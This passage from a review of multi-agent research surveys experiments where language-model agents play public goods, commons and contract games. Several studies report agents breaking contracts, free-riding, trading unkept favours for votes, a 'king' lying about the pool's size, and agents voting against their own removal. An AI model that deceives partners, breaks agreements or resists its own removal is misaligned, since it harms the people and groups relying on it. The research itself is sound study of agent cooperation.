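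In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli say that this rule is a standard part of the naming game and that it can't explain why populations favour particular names, because it treats all names alike. They asked the models whether each was facing one player or a population, and every answer was one player. The models' advice to stick with the first successful name makes sense with a single partner, but in a population it would prevent general agreement, because different pairs start with different names. They also argue that a population following a script shouldn't give up its convention when a few committed agents arrive.

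The reply is convincing about the behaviour of whole populations. If the models were repeating published results, their tipping points should be near the human figure of 25 per cent, but they ranged from 2 to 67 per cent. The models also seem unlikely to have read that they should favour M over Q after one history but not after its mirror image. The objection is stronger for individual agents, whose habit of repeating a successful name may well come from texts about coordination games. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people form conventions in the same way, although Flint Ashery and colleagues say they don't treat their agents as stand-ins for people. Barrie and Törnberg themselves note that experiments with human subjects can have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcomes theory predicts.

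### Which of these are norms?

The table applies the three tests proposed by Anagnou and Salge to the experiments.

| Behaviour | Agents behave alike | Depends on agents' effects on each other | Can differ between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting one colour of berry | Mostly | Probably | Yes |
| Avoiding a harmless berry | Mostly | Yes, since nothing else makes it costly | No, the researchers chose the berry |
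| Using one name, 24 agents | Yes | Yes, by design | Yes, but some names win far more often |
| Using one word, very large populations | Yes, for most pairs | Yes, by design | No |

The entry for planting is only "probably" because nobody disabled the beam in a trained population. Even without punishment, agents also have a reason to plant the leading colour, since it grows fastest, although ordinary learners with the same beam agreed less. Anagnou and Salge themselves think the naming game passes the third test only weakly, because of the collective bias.

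The harmless berry fails the third test because the environment marked the same berry as taboo in every run, although an arbitrary prohibition that a group enforces on its members is close to what most people mean by a norm. It would pass if different populations could come to forbid different berries, as Vinitsky and colleagues' agents did with colours. Those agents also come closer than the others to Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm partly because they expect others to punish violations. Each has learned to predict what the group will punish, but nothing in the design represents an agent's belief that others think it ought to conform.

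## Language models in public goods and commons games

Unlike reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error which behaviour their group punishes, a language-model agent can read in its prompt that punishment is possible and respond in the first round. Researchers have tested whether language models do respond, and whether they cooperate at all, by having groups of them contribute to a shared pot or fish from a shared lake. The results vary with the model, the prompt wording and the group size, and many experiments change more than one of these at once.

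### A choice between two groups

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted their public goods game from a 2006 experiment with people by Özgür Gürerk and others. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. Each agent gets 20 tokens per round, and contributions are multiplied by 1.6. At the start of a round, each agent joins either a group whose members can sanction one another or a group whose members can't, and each group has its own pot. Each member of the sanctioning group can then spend up to 20 further tokens to punish or reward other members. Each token spent on punishment takes three tokens from another member, and each token spent on a reward gives one. Agents can't talk, and the program renumbers them every round, so they can't build reputations or retaliate against a particular agent in later rounds.

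| Players | Mean contribution (of 20) | Joined the sanctioning group (%) | Ratio of punishment to reward | Gave 5 tokens or fewer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93 in the final rounds | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100 | 0.06 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59 | 0.50 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98 | 0.05 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98 | 0.00 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70 | 0.88 | 30 |
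| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100 | 0.71 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43 | 0.22 | 7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48 | 0.08 | 51 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28 | 0.60 | 69 |

The o1 and o3 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, all contributed less than the four ordinary models. Llama's contributions slightly exceeded the human average, while o1-mini's declined to zero.

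People punished more than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. A reward leaves the group's total unchanged because it only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens. A model can punish regularly and still have a low ratio of punishments to rewards if it also gives many rewards, as Llama did. Without punishment, Llama's contributions would have earned each agent about 51 tokens a round, but agents actually earned 47. The difference implies that each agent spent about one token a round on punishment.

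### Do sanctions change what the models do?

Llama's contributions don't seem to depend on how severe punishment is. In single test runs, it gave 18.8 tokens when a punishment took away one token instead of three, and 18.5 when punishing cost three tokens instead of one. GPT-4o mini gave nearly 15 tokens even though it chose the group without sanctions in about 40% of rounds. These results cast doubt on whether the threat of punishment kept contributions up, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't run the game without the sanctioning group.

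Teo (2026) made that comparison in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Teo ran the game from a 2008 study of people by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, with and without a punishment stage. In this game, groups of four play ten rounds. The last column of the table shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive number means the agents punished generous members more.

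| Model size (billion parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per extra token given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

The punishment stage lowered final contributions by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens at every size. In the human data Teo used for comparison, it raised them from 3 tokens to about 15.

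Three of the models clearly engaged in antisocial punishment, and fines for contributing give an agent good reason to contribute less. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 3-billion model punished high and low contributors equally and its contributions fell the most. The largest model aimed its punishment at low contributors, as people usually do, but its contributions still didn't rise.

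Among people, antisocial punishment is often revenge by free-riders who have been fined. Teo's agents hardly retaliated. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt out in the next ranged from −0.13 to 0.12. Two of the three models that punished generous members already did so in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

Teo also called the punishment a "deduction", a "fee" or "points", and found no consistent effect on contributions. He concludes that the cost of sanctions, not the word for them, lowered cooperation. That doesn't follow, because the cost was the same in all four versions, so comparing them can't show its effect. The amounts of punishment are also uncertain, because the program recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer.

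A sanction changes behaviour only if agents direct it at free-riders and the free-riders then give more. Most of the Qwen models did not target free-riders, and when one did, the free-riders did not give more. Llama's contributions also did not change with the size of the fine, which together with the Qwen results suggests that sanctions do not affect how much many language models contribute. However, an o1-mini agent explained that it gave nothing because the group it had joined had no enforcement, so it might have given more if it had been unable to leave the sanctioning group. A better test would replace the punishers with a program that fines every free-rider, and then check whether the models change their contributions.

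### Reasoning, or the goal in the prompt?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models free-ride. But all of their reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the difference could come from some other part of how the company trained them. Within a single model, o3-mini, more reasoning went with higher average contributions, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 12.6 at high effort. At medium effort no agents free-rode, because they gave about ten tokens whatever happened. At high effort, 30 per cent of contributions were 5 tokens or fewer, but that figure comes from a single run.

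The agents' explanations suggest that some of the ordinary models' cooperation may rest on poor arithmetic, which reasoning could correct. A Llama agent wrote that giving 20 tokens would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". The second half is wrong, because each token returns only 0.23 to its giver when all seven agents share a pot. A model that did the sum correctly would give less, unless it also took into account the others' payoffs or possible rewards for giving. However, the explanation a model writes down isn't necessarily what produced its choice.

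The prompt also gave the agents no goal. In CoopEval, the prompt does give them a selfish goal, and recent models defected in one-off dilemmas whether reasoning was switched on or off.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a stated goal directly. In its collective-risk game, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, they all lose everything with probability *p*. If the players split the target equally, each keeps 20 units, while if nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. So the group does better on average by giving nothing when *p* is below one half, and by just reaching the target when *p* is above one half.

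Four of the five models gave roughly 20 units at every risk above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually gave far more than was needed. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also gave when the risk was zero, which lowers the giver's payoff and helps nobody. Extreme caution might explain giving 20 units to avoid a 10 per cent chance of ruin, but it can't explain giving when there is no risk.

The original prompt used the term "climate account" and instructed the group to reach the target. Replacing this with neutral language made little difference when the risk was zero. Huynh and colleagues then added a statement at the start of the prompt that only the agent's own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average number of units each agent contributed.

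| Model | Neutral wording, no risk | Selfish goal, no risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The selfish goal sharply cut contributions from Qwen3-235B, even though the version in this experiment has no reasoning mode. One sentence in a prompt can therefore produce the effect that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues attribute to reasoning. However, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from low contributions at low risk to the full share at high risk under that goal. Claude and Gemini went back to giving 20 units at a risk of 10 per cent, when giving nothing would have left them with 36 on average. Under the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and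 GPT-5.6 Luna gave about the same amount at every level of risk, although in separate questions they mostly identified correctly which plan paid more at each level.

A model seems more likely to free-ride when it both works out its own payoff and treats that payoff as its goal. This explanation fits the evidence better than the claim that reasoning causes free-riding, which is too broad. The calculation can come from reasoning and the goal from a prompt. Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording of the selfish goal and no generous goal, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from selfishness and how much from having any goal at all.

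### The shared lake

In a commons, restraint can be in an agent's own interest, because a fisher who empties the lake has nothing to catch next month. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a commons game for language models called GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five copies of one model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch, and all the catches happen at once.
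2. The program announces what everyone caught, and the agents discuss it in ordinary language.
3. The remaining fish double in number, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake is dead.

The game lasts 12 months. As with the pond in the earlier example, five agents can each take ten tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, but taking slightly more will ruin it. If each agent takes 12 tons a month, the stock falls to 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when the agents empty the lake.

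Piatti and colleagues wrote two more versions with the same mathematics, one about sheep on a pasture and the other about factories that pollute a river. They ran each model five times in every version, with instructions that contained no hint of whether to be greedy or cooperative. GPT-4o preserved the resource for the full year in 53 per cent of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 per cent. Most of the other models never did, and several used up everything in the first month.

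Models did better in the lake scenario than in the pasture or river scenarios, although all three were the same game. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier to think about because it involves only fish, whereas the pasture involves both sheep and grass. Discussion between the agents reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and most of what they wrote to each other was negotiation.

The researchers blame the failures mainly on agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches. They tested a remedy they call universalization, after the moral idea of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) gives the prompt's wording, which states a sustainable limit and warns that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more. Groups with this prompt lasted significantly longer.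 But the prompt gives agents the limit, so the improvement is better evidence that they couldn't work it out themselves than that moral reasoning made them less greedy.

### Newer models in harder commons

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, put eight newer models in a fishery where agents can starve. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round, lives off its savings if it catches less, and drops out permanently when the savings run out. A full lake yields 50 units a round and the five agents need only 35, but in runs without any laws, all five survived the 12 rounds just 52.5 per cent of the time.

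Rehm's test is stricter than GovSim's, because one starved agent counts as a failure, so that result does not show a lack of progress since GPT-4o. In 72.5 per cent of Rehm's runs, at least one agent was left in the last round, which is closer to what GovSim measures. This figure is an average over eight models, some of them small and cheap, while GovSim's 53 per cent was the best result of any model in 2024. However, GovSim's figure includes the pasture and the river, which models found harder.

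The newer models did much worse when fish became scarce. In one version the lake's capacity gradually fell, and the agents had to save part of their early catch to get through the later rounds. All five survived in only 5 per cent of runs.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 shared an energy reserve that refilled itself, and each copy was told to keep its own electricity running. All three models preserved the reserve as long as it could refill as fast as the group needed energy. When the group's needs exceeded the fastest possible refill by 20 per cent, the models overdrew the reserve, and between rounds 5 and 7 it fell below the level at which it refilled fastest.

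The agents behaved as if they cared mainly about the present. The researchers calculated that selfish users who gave reasonable weight to later rounds would have kept the reserve going, so self-interest doesn't explain the result. Because the agents couldn't communicate and were told to protect their own supply, the experiment can't separate the model's influence from the prompt's.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, also made the problem harder by not telling agents how their actions affected their payoffs. The agents had to learn this from their own results and those of others. They could punish each other and vote on a group norm. When fish multiplied quickly, groups of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 survived significantly longer than groups of any other model and often reached the 50-round limit.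 Groups of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 levelled off at about 30 rounds. Some smaller models did worse when prompted to start as altruists, because they caught too little and starved.

Reasoning helped in Rehm's fishery as well. In the version with the greatest scarcity, where agents could pass laws, extended reasoning raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. All of those successes depended on removing members from the group, so they are weak evidence of cooperation. Still, these results make it unlikely that reasoning harms cooperation in general. An agent that calculates its own payoff in a public goods game with anonymous partners finds that giving is a loss, but in a commons it can find that overfishing will leave it hungry.

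### Larger groups and larger populations

GovSim has five agents because the model must run again for every decision and conversation. In their 2026 study of hundreds of agents, Willis and colleagues avoided these repeated runs by having Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each write complete strategies and then translate them into code. They prompted the models for either a collective or a selfish strategy, using four synonyms for each. Every model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a commons game. A strategy could depend only on how many players had cooperated in earlier rounds, not on which ones.

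The researchers then simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude for their AI assistant. The assistants play 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. Users copy one another under the usual imitation formula. Selection is moderate, so even with the largest possible difference in payoffs, a user copies another only 73 per cent of the time. The table shows the populations after 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0 for the worst possible total payoff to 100 for the best.

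| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 (%) | Collective users, groups of 64 (%) | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40 | 11 | 65 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18 | 9 | 57 | 23 |
| Commons | 56 | 19 | 91 | 15 |

Chance helps collective users in small groups. If half the population is collective, a collective user in a group of 4 has a one in eight chance that all three partners are collective too, and such groups earn enough to attract imitators. In a group of 64 this almost never happens. Larger groups also weaken the incentive to contribute, because the multiplication factor in the public goods game stays at 2. A contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of 4 and about 3 per cent in a group of 64. The simulation doesn't separate the effect of chance from the effect of incentives.

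The choice of model also matters, but its effect differs between the games. When all players used selfish strategies in the public goods game, Gemini's strategies still achieved good welfare because many of them cooperated until the last round, while GPT's strategies came close to the worst possible result. In the commons game with groups of 64, Gemini's strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare even when all players used collective strategies. None of these games includes punishment, reputation or communication, so the simulation shows the effects of imitation without any restraint on free-riders.

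Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population can favour cooperation. They kept the groups at six players and varied the size of the population they were drawn from. When the population is a single group, imitation favours whoever gives least, because all six members share the same pool and the lowest contributor ends up with the most. The lowest contributor was Qwen3-235B, which usually gave two units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. At a risk of 90 per cent, groups chosen by this imitation process reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for groups of models picked at random.

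In a population of 30, agents are also compared with members of other groups. Qwen often ruined its own group by stopping early, so at moderate and high risk imitation favoured Gemini, which almost always gave exactly its share. The two results are compatible because Willis and colleagues enlarged the group that shares the benefit, while Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population and kept group size fixed.

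Imitation helped little among agents that make every decision themselves. In Gupta and colleagues' commons game, groups survived an average of 16.2 rounds when members could neither see who was doing well nor vote on a norm, 17.6 when they could only see who was doing well, and 27.1 when they could only vote on a norm. Imitation may have helped so little because the member with the most fish is often the one overfishing.

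### One or two unusual agents

A single agent can spoil cooperation among the rest. In the collective-risk game, groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 games out of 30. The Gemini agents split the target exactly, so the group falls short if a partner skips the last contribution. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents play together for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

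In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had ten agents play a public goods game for ten rounds with a multiplication factor of 3. Zero, one or two of the agents were simple programs committed to contributing everything, and the others ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Without committed agents, contributions started at around 55 per cent of each agent's wealth and fell by about three percentage points a round. One committed agent almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a slight rise. Publishing every agent's contribution, instead of only the average, had about the same effect as one committed agent.

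Hu and colleagues argue that the language models' underlying willingness to cooperate fell. With committed agents present, the models underestimated what the others would give, and they gave less than their own estimates. Part of this may be an artefact. If an agent and seven others each give half their wealth, adding two members who give everything raises the average of the other nine to 61 per cent. The agent then looks like a free-rider even though it still gives half.

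In an eleventh round, each agent played with nine strangers. Agents that had spent ten rounds with committed cooperators gave no more than the rest. Contributions depended far more on the model. Gemini remained generous, DeepSeek gave about 4 tokens out of 10, and GPT-4.1 gave very little, although it gave more if it had previously played with two committed agents and contributions had been public.

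Hu and colleagues conclude that the models complied with a norm without adopting it. Their test makes any other result unlikely, because they deleted the record of the first ten rounds and left each agent only a summary of its latest beliefs. They did not retrain the models, so any lasting effect could have carried into the eleventh round only through that summary.

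## Contracts, mediators and rules that agents write themselves

Retaliation, fines and a bad reputation come after an offence. Agents can also change the game before they play it, by agreeing on payments, letting a mediator decide for them or writing their own rules. Cooperating can then be the better choice from the start, provided somebody carries out the agreement.

### Changing the payoffs in advance

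In the prisoner's dilemma used in *CoopEval*, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. Before playing, both players could sign a contract that requires anyone who defects to give the other player 1.5 points. The same penalty appears in an example in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022). If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

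| Other player's move | Cooperate, no contract | Defect, no contract | Cooperate, contract | Defect, contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Defects | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Without the contract, a player earns one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, but under the contract the player earns half a point less. Any fine above 1 point makes defecting worse than cooperating. If both players understand this, nobody is fined. If somebody is, the points go to the wronged player, whereas costly punishment would destroy them.

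Selfish players have a reason to sign because the contract raises their payoff from 1 to 2. But since any player can refuse, a contract has to offer something to everyone it binds. In Clean Up, for example, an agent gets no apples while it cleans. According to *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, no agent would consent to a contract that only required it to clean, but it might accept one that paid it for cleaning. Contracts that prescribe actions are also harder to write. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that agents would have to specify each agent's action in every possible situation, and might have to pay for a new contract at every step.

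A mediator is a third party, such as a program, to which players can delegate their move. It needs no payments, and everyone knows its plan in advance. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, a player earns 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for the player, so delegating and defecting earn the same. A player therefore never earns less by delegating than by defecting.

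### Comparing the mechanisms

Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues built *CoopEval* to compare contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma;
- a public goods game with three players;
- a trust game in which both players choose at the same time;
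- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price and the cheaper one earns more.

Every agent was prompted to maximise its own points. For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a design, and the group then voted on which one to use. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everybody defects and 1 is the payoff if everybody cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for higher payoffs |
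|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation did worst of the mechanisms in CoopEval, and extra information about past partners made it even less effective. One problem was that the models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, so agents gained little from a good record. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, by contrast, Claude agents became more cooperative when they could see further back.

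A contract simplifies an agent's decision because, once it is in force, the agent only has to compare its own payoffs. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made the payoff for cooperating at least as high as the payoff for defecting, whatever the others did. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, because the agents usually voted for it and then accepted it.

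The gains weren't always equal. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Contracts can produce such differences because they move points between players. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

The last column of the table comes from a calculation in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, cooperating only gives points away. GPT-4o, the one model that still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, earned the least and disappeared. The others had nobody left to exploit, so the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. GPT-4o also earned the least under repetition, mediators and contracts, but in those cases because it was unreliable. It sometimes recognised that delegating was the best move and still chose at random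 to "stay unpredictable". As unreliable agents became rarer, the others met more cooperative partners, and payoffs rose almost to the maximum.

Selection therefore raised cooperation only where cooperators earned more. Only the original six models could spread, so the calculation can't show whether cooperation would survive new kinds of agent, such as one built to write contracts that exploit its partners. Axelrod's simulation of his tournament entries had the same limitation.

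Suppose a game has an equilibrium, such as universal defection, in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone, but everyone would prefer some other outcome. Tewolde and colleagues proved that with a contract or mediator, selfish players can reach the better outcome in equilibrium. The players can also do so with repetition or the fuller form of reputation, if further rounds are likely enough. In that case, they follow the better plan until somebody deviates, after which they all defect.

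The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will achieve it, because universal defection is still an equilibrium under every mechanism in the table. For example, if everyone else rejects every contract and defects, a single player gains nothing by accepting one. In theory the mechanisms can support cooperation equally well, but the models' average payoffs ranged from 0.23 to 0.80.

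### Who enforces the contract?

In CoopEval, the software transfers the points without error and without charging any agent, as in most simulations with binding agreements. This removes the second-order free-rider problem by assumption, because no agent has to give anything up to make the others comply.

For a contract between two players, the assumption may be fairly harmless. If an enforcer charged each player in the prisoner's dilemma half a point per game, each would still get 1.5 points by signing, instead of 1. The enforcer could also turn away anyone who hadn't paid. Contracts are harder to establish in groups, because an agent that stays out of a contract to fund a public good still receives its share of the pot, so every agent would like the others to sign without it. Letting any agent veto the contract solves this, since an agent that refuses also loses the benefit, but it allows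 one erratic agent to block everyone. If each agent accepts a good contract with probability 0.95, three agents all accept it 86 per cent of the time and twenty agents only 36 per cent.

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested whether language models keep a contract that nobody enforces. Two models negotiated a catering contract in ordinary language, then made payments and deliveries over several weeks, with random prices, spoilage and losses in transit. Depending on the model and setting, agents broke the contract against a cooperative partner in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes. They did so even when the contract was easy to fulfil. Instructing them not to defect, or adding institutional incentives to the prompt, reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but the agents also earned significantly less.

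Insisting on enforcement makes sense with such partners. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models in the employer's role mostly chose enforceable incentive contracts, whereas people often chose bonuses based on trust.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares unenforced promises with two kinds of enforced contract. Two players cross a small board, using up a chip of the square's colour for each step. Each has plenty of chips in one colour and none in the other, so they promise to supply chips for some of each other's later steps. Without contracts, the players broke 32 per cent of these promises, ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these breaches were not deliberate, because a player could run out of chips.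 When the players signed a contract that the program carried out automatically, their joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

The second kind of contract stayed in ordinary language, and a separate language model judged whether it covered each move. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players reached the goal in 46 per cent of games with a judged contract, 61 per cent with no contract and 79 per cent with a coded one. The judge doesn't seem to have caused the low success rate. Both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player. Enforcement couldn't help with the rest, so the players still had to trade for them, and those with a judged contract traded much less. When they declined a trade, they nearly always cited the contract as the reason.

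### Rules from deliberation and rules from search

Contracts bind the agents that sign them, but a group can also vote on rules for all its members. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents wrote for themselves with rules found by an automated search. Six copies of GPT-OSS-120B played a public goods game, a trading game and a grid world. In groups that wrote their own rules, agents proposed amendments every ten turns and adopted them by majority vote. In the search, a language model repeatedly rewrote a set of rules, keeping versions that scored well in trial games. The researchers then imposed the resulting rules on new groups.

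The score for the public goods game combined wealth, survival and conflict, and could reach about 0.6. Groups scored 0.34 without rules, 0.38 with their own rules and 0.47 with the evolved rules. The evolved rules required agents to contribute all ten tokens, to announce that they would, and to spend one token punishing a player who had given less.

None of the 30 deliberations, ten for each game, produced a proposal for costly punishment by peers. But 29 of the 30 groups adopted penalties of some kind, which is evidence against Niranjani and colleagues' conclusion that self-governing groups are reluctant to pass sanctions against their own members. The data suggest instead that the agents were willing to pass sanctions but left the work and cost of enforcement to a system that didn't exist. Under one rule, for example, the system would automatically deduct any missing contribution, but nothing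 in the simulation did so. The result is also weaker than the count of 30 suggests, because agents in the trading game had no means of punishing anyone.

It's also unclear whether punishment made the evolved rules successful. In the public goods game, agents spent nothing on punishment in any run. The threat may have been enough, or the agents may simply have obeyed the instruction to contribute ten tokens. Running the same rules without the punishment clause would help separate these explanations.

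The evolved rules also couldn't adapt. When Niranjani and colleagues lowered the multiplication factor from 1.5 to 0.75, contributing became wasteful, since ten tokens from every player came back as 7.5 each. Groups with the evolved rules kept contributing and scored 0.48. Groups without rules scored 0.51, and the deliberating groups, which could see the new factor and adjust, scored 0.54.

### Laws that run as code

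In Rehm's fishery, the penalties were enforced because agents wrote their laws as short computer programs. A checker tested each proposal on a copy of the game and showed voters its predicted effects. If a majority approved the law, it ran automatically in every later round. Laws could limit catches, impose fines, redistribute fish or permanently remove a member.

When fish were plentiful, nobody starved in 75 per cent of runs with law-making, compared with 52.5 per cent without it. This difference may be due to chance, as it was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank, laws made almost no difference. In the harshest version, the lake could eventually feed only four of the five agents, and groups with laws avoided starvation in 2.5 per cent of runs.

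Across all versions, 16.9 per cent of the agents' proposals were laws whose preview named somebody for removal. Only 1.6 per cent of these passed, compared with 35.4 per cent of catch limits. Rehm sees the vote as the main obstacle to removal. However, 91 of the 118 such proposals in the harshest version would have removed at least two members at once, although a healthy lake required removing only one. Voters therefore had good reason to reject many of them.

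To see what influenced the votes, Rehm took one law from a run and presented it to eight models in different forms. Support was 8 per cent when the preview showed a named agent leaving immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later round, so that the preview showed no victim. Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had noticed it. When the ballot named the future victim, support fell to 33 per cent, mostly because agents opposed their own removal. Naming another agent lowered support by only about 5 percentage points.

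When one agent in the fishery simulation could pass laws alone, every removal law passed, but groups still avoided starvation in only 15 per cent of runs. With a shared reserve of 100 units instead, groups avoided starvation in 27.5 per cent of runs, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members.

### Managers, elected leaders and kings

Some groups have no binding rules but give one member a special role. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim, the commons game of Piatti and colleagues. Candidates proposed a plan for using the resource, the others voted, and the winner's plan guided the next round. Elected leadership raised the groups' welfare score by 55.4 per cent and their survival time by 128.6 per cent. Every agent still chose its own catch, so the leader couldn't enforce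 the plan, but it may have helped by giving everyone the same target. However, the election wasn't the only difference between the groups, because the candidates had assigned personalities, from altruistic to competitive, while the leaderless groups contained only neutral agents.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, let a manager fine or reward the four other players in a public goods game. The manager saw every contribution, and whatever it spent came out of its own payoff. Grok 3 contributed something in 16 per cent of cases without a manager and in 100 per cent with one. Seyedin and colleagues credit the manager, but the groups without one in this comparison also couldn't communicate. In a separate test with communication and no manager, Grok contributed 95 per cent of the time, so most of the improvement could have come from communication.

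Since managers pay for enforcement themselves, they can become second-order free-riders by fining nobody. Elections rarely removed managers, though they are meant to remove those who neglect the job. Groups of identical models never replaced a sitting manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. When the job came with a salary of five tokens a round, agents from five of the six model families privately offered favours for votes, compared with two families when there was no salary. Nobody enforced these deals, and the agents kept only 18 per cent of those the researchers could trace.

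Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, studied leaders whom nobody could restrain. Four agents share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120. In the unequal versions, three agents take their shares first. A "boss" then takes up to $30, the same limit as the others, while a "king" can take everything that remains. Across eleven models, compared with groups of equals, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds fell by 34.5 per cent with a boss, 72.7 per cent with a king, and 87.3 per cent with a king who could also lie about the size of the pool.

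The kings were also acting against their own interests. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves. If the other three take $15 each, a king can empty the pool by taking the remaining $75, which earns it $25 once. If it takes $15 instead, it earns $20 and the pool recovers, so it can earn $240 over 12 rounds. GPT-4o-mini took 96 per cent of the remaining pool as king, and its groups collapsed almost at once. Yet it picked a sustainable amount every time in a separate test, and groups of equals running on the same model always preserved the pool.

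## AI agents that share budgets, divide tasks and set prices

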